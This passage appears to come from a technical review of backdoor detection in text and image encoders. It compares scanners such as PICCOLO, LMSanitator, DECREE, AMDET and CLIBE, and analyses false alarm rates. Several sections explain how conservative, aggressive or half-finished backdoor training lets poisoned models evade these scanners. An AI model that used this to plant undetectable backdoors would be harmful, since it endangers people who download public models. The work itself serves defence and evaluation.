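Other models gave similar results. With a sentence trigger in the forum task, PICCOLO caught every moderately trained backdoor in the text model Electra-base, but only 22% of the conservative ones and 20% of the aggressive ones. For a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 77% for moderate backdoors to 17% for conservative ones and 7% for aggressive ones.

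I find PICCOLO's result on film reviews just as worrying, because it involves no evasion.

On 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a public competition in backdoor detection, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoors. It detected only 2% of the moderately trained ones in film-review classifiers, so its benchmark score poorly predicted its performance even on ordinary backdoors. Yan and colleagues give false alarm rates only for the benchmark (4% for PICCOLO, 17% for DBS and none for the meta-classifier), so it is unclear whether looser thresholds would have caught the missed backdoors without too many false alarms.

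### Why detection fell, and what carries over to encoders

Conservative and aggressive training defeat a trigger search in different ways. Yan and colleagues plotted the scanner's loss around the true trigger for models with a sentence trigger. After moderate training, the loss at the trigger was about 0.6. After conservative training it was about 5.0, so a search could find the right trigger and still reject it. After aggressive training, the loss was nearly flat except very close to the trigger, which left the search with little gradient to follow.

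The meta-classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weights far from those of any model in its training set. Yan and colleagues suggest that adding aggressively trained models to that set might fix this, but they didn't test it.

These studies covered classifiers that an attacker had poisoned for a known task. They didn't test LMSanitator, Patronus, DECREE or AMDET, so their detection rates don't apply to encoder scanners. But all four encoder scanners also follow a gradient and compare the result with a threshold, so both problems could affect them.

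Aggressive training could be a particular problem for LMSanitator on large encoders, where its search already converges less easily. However, its soft prompt can take values that match no real word, so it may reach the target vector without passing near the trigger.

Half-trained backdoors, which a careful attacker might release, would test the scanners' detection thresholds, but two evaluations left them out. Wei and colleagues discarded poisoned encoders whose training losses hadn't fully converged, and replaced them until they had 30 for each attack. Feng and colleagues kept only the strongest image-target backdoors when they tested DECREE. AMDET could also be vulnerable, because the similarity between a triggered sentence's tokens rises gradually during backdoor training. An attacker who stopped early might leave the similarity below AMDET's cut-off of 0.8.

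A barely trained backdoor in an encoder might not survive fine-tuning. The attacker in Yan and colleagues' study avoids that risk by releasing a finished classifier.

### Reruns by rivals

Zhao and colleagues reran LMSanitator to compare it with their own scanner, Patronus, using their rebuilt version that searches for words. These are the shares of planted whole-word triggers that each scanner found:

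| Attack | LMSanitator, 25 rounds | LMSanitator, 50 rounds | LMSanitator, 100 rounds | Patronus, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 66% | 72% | 76% | 86% |
| POR-1 | 42% | 51% | 61% | 77% |
| POR-2 | 53% | 62% | 70% | 84% |

LMSanitator's recall of 61% to 76% and the 94.8% that Wei and colleagues report measure different things. Wei and colleagues counted target vectors, which their scanner could reach without identifying any word. They also ran 1,000 searches per encoder. When they simulated stopping after 200 searches without a new vector, recall was 90.5%.

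The rerun also used different triggers, with whole words such as "Riemann" and "pulchritude" in place of Wei and colleagues' short fragments such as "cf" and "mn". The rebuilt LMSanitator found between 90% and 93% of single-token triggers after 100 rounds, close to the original figure.

The rerun therefore doesn't contradict the 94.8%. Recall was also still rising at 100 rounds. A fairer test would run the original LMSanitator on encoders with whole-word triggers and count the target vectors it finds.

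*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports a retest of DECREE by the developers of BadVision, an attack on the image encoders that chatbots use to answer questions about pictures. They first ran DECREE on BadEncoder backdoors in two encoders, CLIP and EVA. Every score was below the threshold of 0.1, so DECREE detected every backdoor, as it had when Feng and colleagues tested it on their own BadEncoder models.

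However, these BadEncoder models may have been unusually easy to catch because the poisoning had damaged the encoders' ordinary functions. LLaVA, a chatbot that can interpret images, performed far worse when built on these encoders, even when no trigger was present.

DECREE missed BadVision's backdoored encoders, which scored 0.220 for CLIP and 0.498 for EVA. Clean encoders had similar scores, so raising the threshold to catch the backdoored ones would cause false alarms. The DECREE tests of INACTIVE and IPBA are less informative because they didn't include a comparison with clean encoders.

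### Two public checkpoints with known backdoors

The NeuBA release on HuggingFace has two poisoned encoders, one based on BERT and one on RoBERTa, each with six backdoors. The triggers include mathematical symbols such as ≈ and word fragments such as "practition".

Wei and colleagues ran 1,000 LMSanitator searches on each encoder and found all six target vectors in the RoBERTa model and five of six in the BERT model. Someone else had poisoned the encoders, so this result can't be due to a quirk in how Wei and colleagues carry out the attack.

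The case study that Wei and colleagues call "real-world" was not much like scanning an unfamiliar download, because they knew that both encoders had backdoors and how many to expect. They also used the settings for a long search instead of those for an ordinary scan. The result supports the search method, but testing two encoders provides little evidence about the detection rate.

### Backdoor-like behaviour that nobody planted

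A scanner can also find something that behaves like a backdoor in a model that nobody is known to have attacked. Wang and colleagues, who developed AMDET, searched the text encoder of OpenAI's original CLIP and found an embedding that behaves this way. They loaded the embedding into an image generator that uses CLIP to read prompts. The generator then produced nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described.

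Wang and colleagues call this a natural backdoor feature. They compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, small changes that mislead a model on almost any input even though nobody trained it to respond to them. The embedding matches no real word, so typing can't trigger the effect. Someone would have to load the embedding into the system directly.

AMDET can't properly check the original CLIP, because its anchor loss compares the suspect encoder with a trusted one. If both are the same model, their outputs are always identical and the loss never changes. Wang and colleagues reasonably assume that OpenAI's model is clean, but their scan doesn't show that it is.

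### Looking for malicious backdoors

Zeng and colleagues ran CLIBE, their scanner for backdoor triggers based on style or sentence structure, on 49 text models from HuggingFace with more than 100 downloads a month. They did not know in advance whether any of the models had a backdoor, and CLIBE flagged three.

Zeng and colleagues then tested the flagged models with triggered texts. Two of the models, which had scored just below CLIBE's threshold of 2.0, made few errors. The researchers reported one model to HuggingFace as potentially backdoored. HuggingFace thanked them and suggested discussing it on the site's forum, but did not confirm that anyone had planted a backdoor.

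Three alarms could also occur if none of the models had a backdoor. In its main tests, CLIBE wrongly flagged about 3% of clean classifiers. At that rate, a scan of 49 clean models would produce three or more false alarms about 18% of the time.

None of these studies confirms a malicious backdoor in an encoder in circulation. The NeuBA checkpoints are research demonstrations, and nobody is known to have planted the features in CLIP. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the danger is small, because researchers have scanned so few models. If one public model in 1,000 were poisoned, a random sample of 49 would have about a 5% chance of including one.

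### How often scanners flag clean encoders

Wei and colleagues give the fullest count of false alarms. These are LMSanitator's results for each of the three positions they tested:

| Clean encoder | Start marker | Blank in a prompt | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 7 of 60 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9 of 60 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| BERT-large | 8 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
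| BERT-base | 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

There were 29 false alarms in 480 checks, or 6.0%. The rate was 10% for the start marker and under 1% for ordinary words.

A user who doesn't know which position an attacker chose would have to check all three. For RoBERTa-base, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26% if the errors were independent, or 15% if the same encoders caused alarms at every position.

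AMDET's false alarm rate depends on the type of encoder. Assuming equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the published precision and detection rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of clean CLIP and LongCLIP models and none of the clean SigLIP models. The threshold tests on CLIP, however, imply a rate of about 31% at the same settings.

These rates may not hold for the more varied models on a public hub. Wei and colleagues made their clean models by fine-tuning the four original encoders on six datasets with 20 random seeds each, so a natural feature of one encoder could cause false alarms in many of the models fine-tuned from it. This might be why RoBERTa-base accounts for 13 of the 29 false alarms and BERT-base for none.

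### Why most alarms could be false

Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when real backdoors are rare. The following example uses invented numbers, since nobody knows how many public encoders are poisoned. Suppose that one encoder in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean encoders. Among 100,000 encoders, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
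|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The share of flagged encoders that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{90}{5{,}085} \;\approx\; 1.8\%$$

In tests, LMSanitator detected 91.7% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 6.0% of clean ones. At those rates, if one in 1,000 scanned models were backdoored, only about 1.5% of its alarms would be correct.

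False alarms may not matter much to someone choosing an encoder, because they can download a different one. A hub can't remove thousands of harmless models so easily. HuggingFace held more than 800,000 models of all kinds when Zeng and colleagues wrote their paper, so a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 40,000 false alarms.

The probability that an encoder is poisoned after an alarm depends heavily on the starting probability. If a user already had reason to think an encoder had a one in ten chance of being poisoned, an alarm from the same scanner would raise that to about 67%. In the original example, a clean result would lower the probability from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500, provided the attacker hadn't built the backdoor to evade the scanner.

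A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 1.8% to about 24%, but only if the two scanners made independent mistakes. Two scanners that both respond to natural features would often flag the same clean encoders.

For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is that low, its developers would need to scan about 3,300 independent clean encoders without a false alarm.
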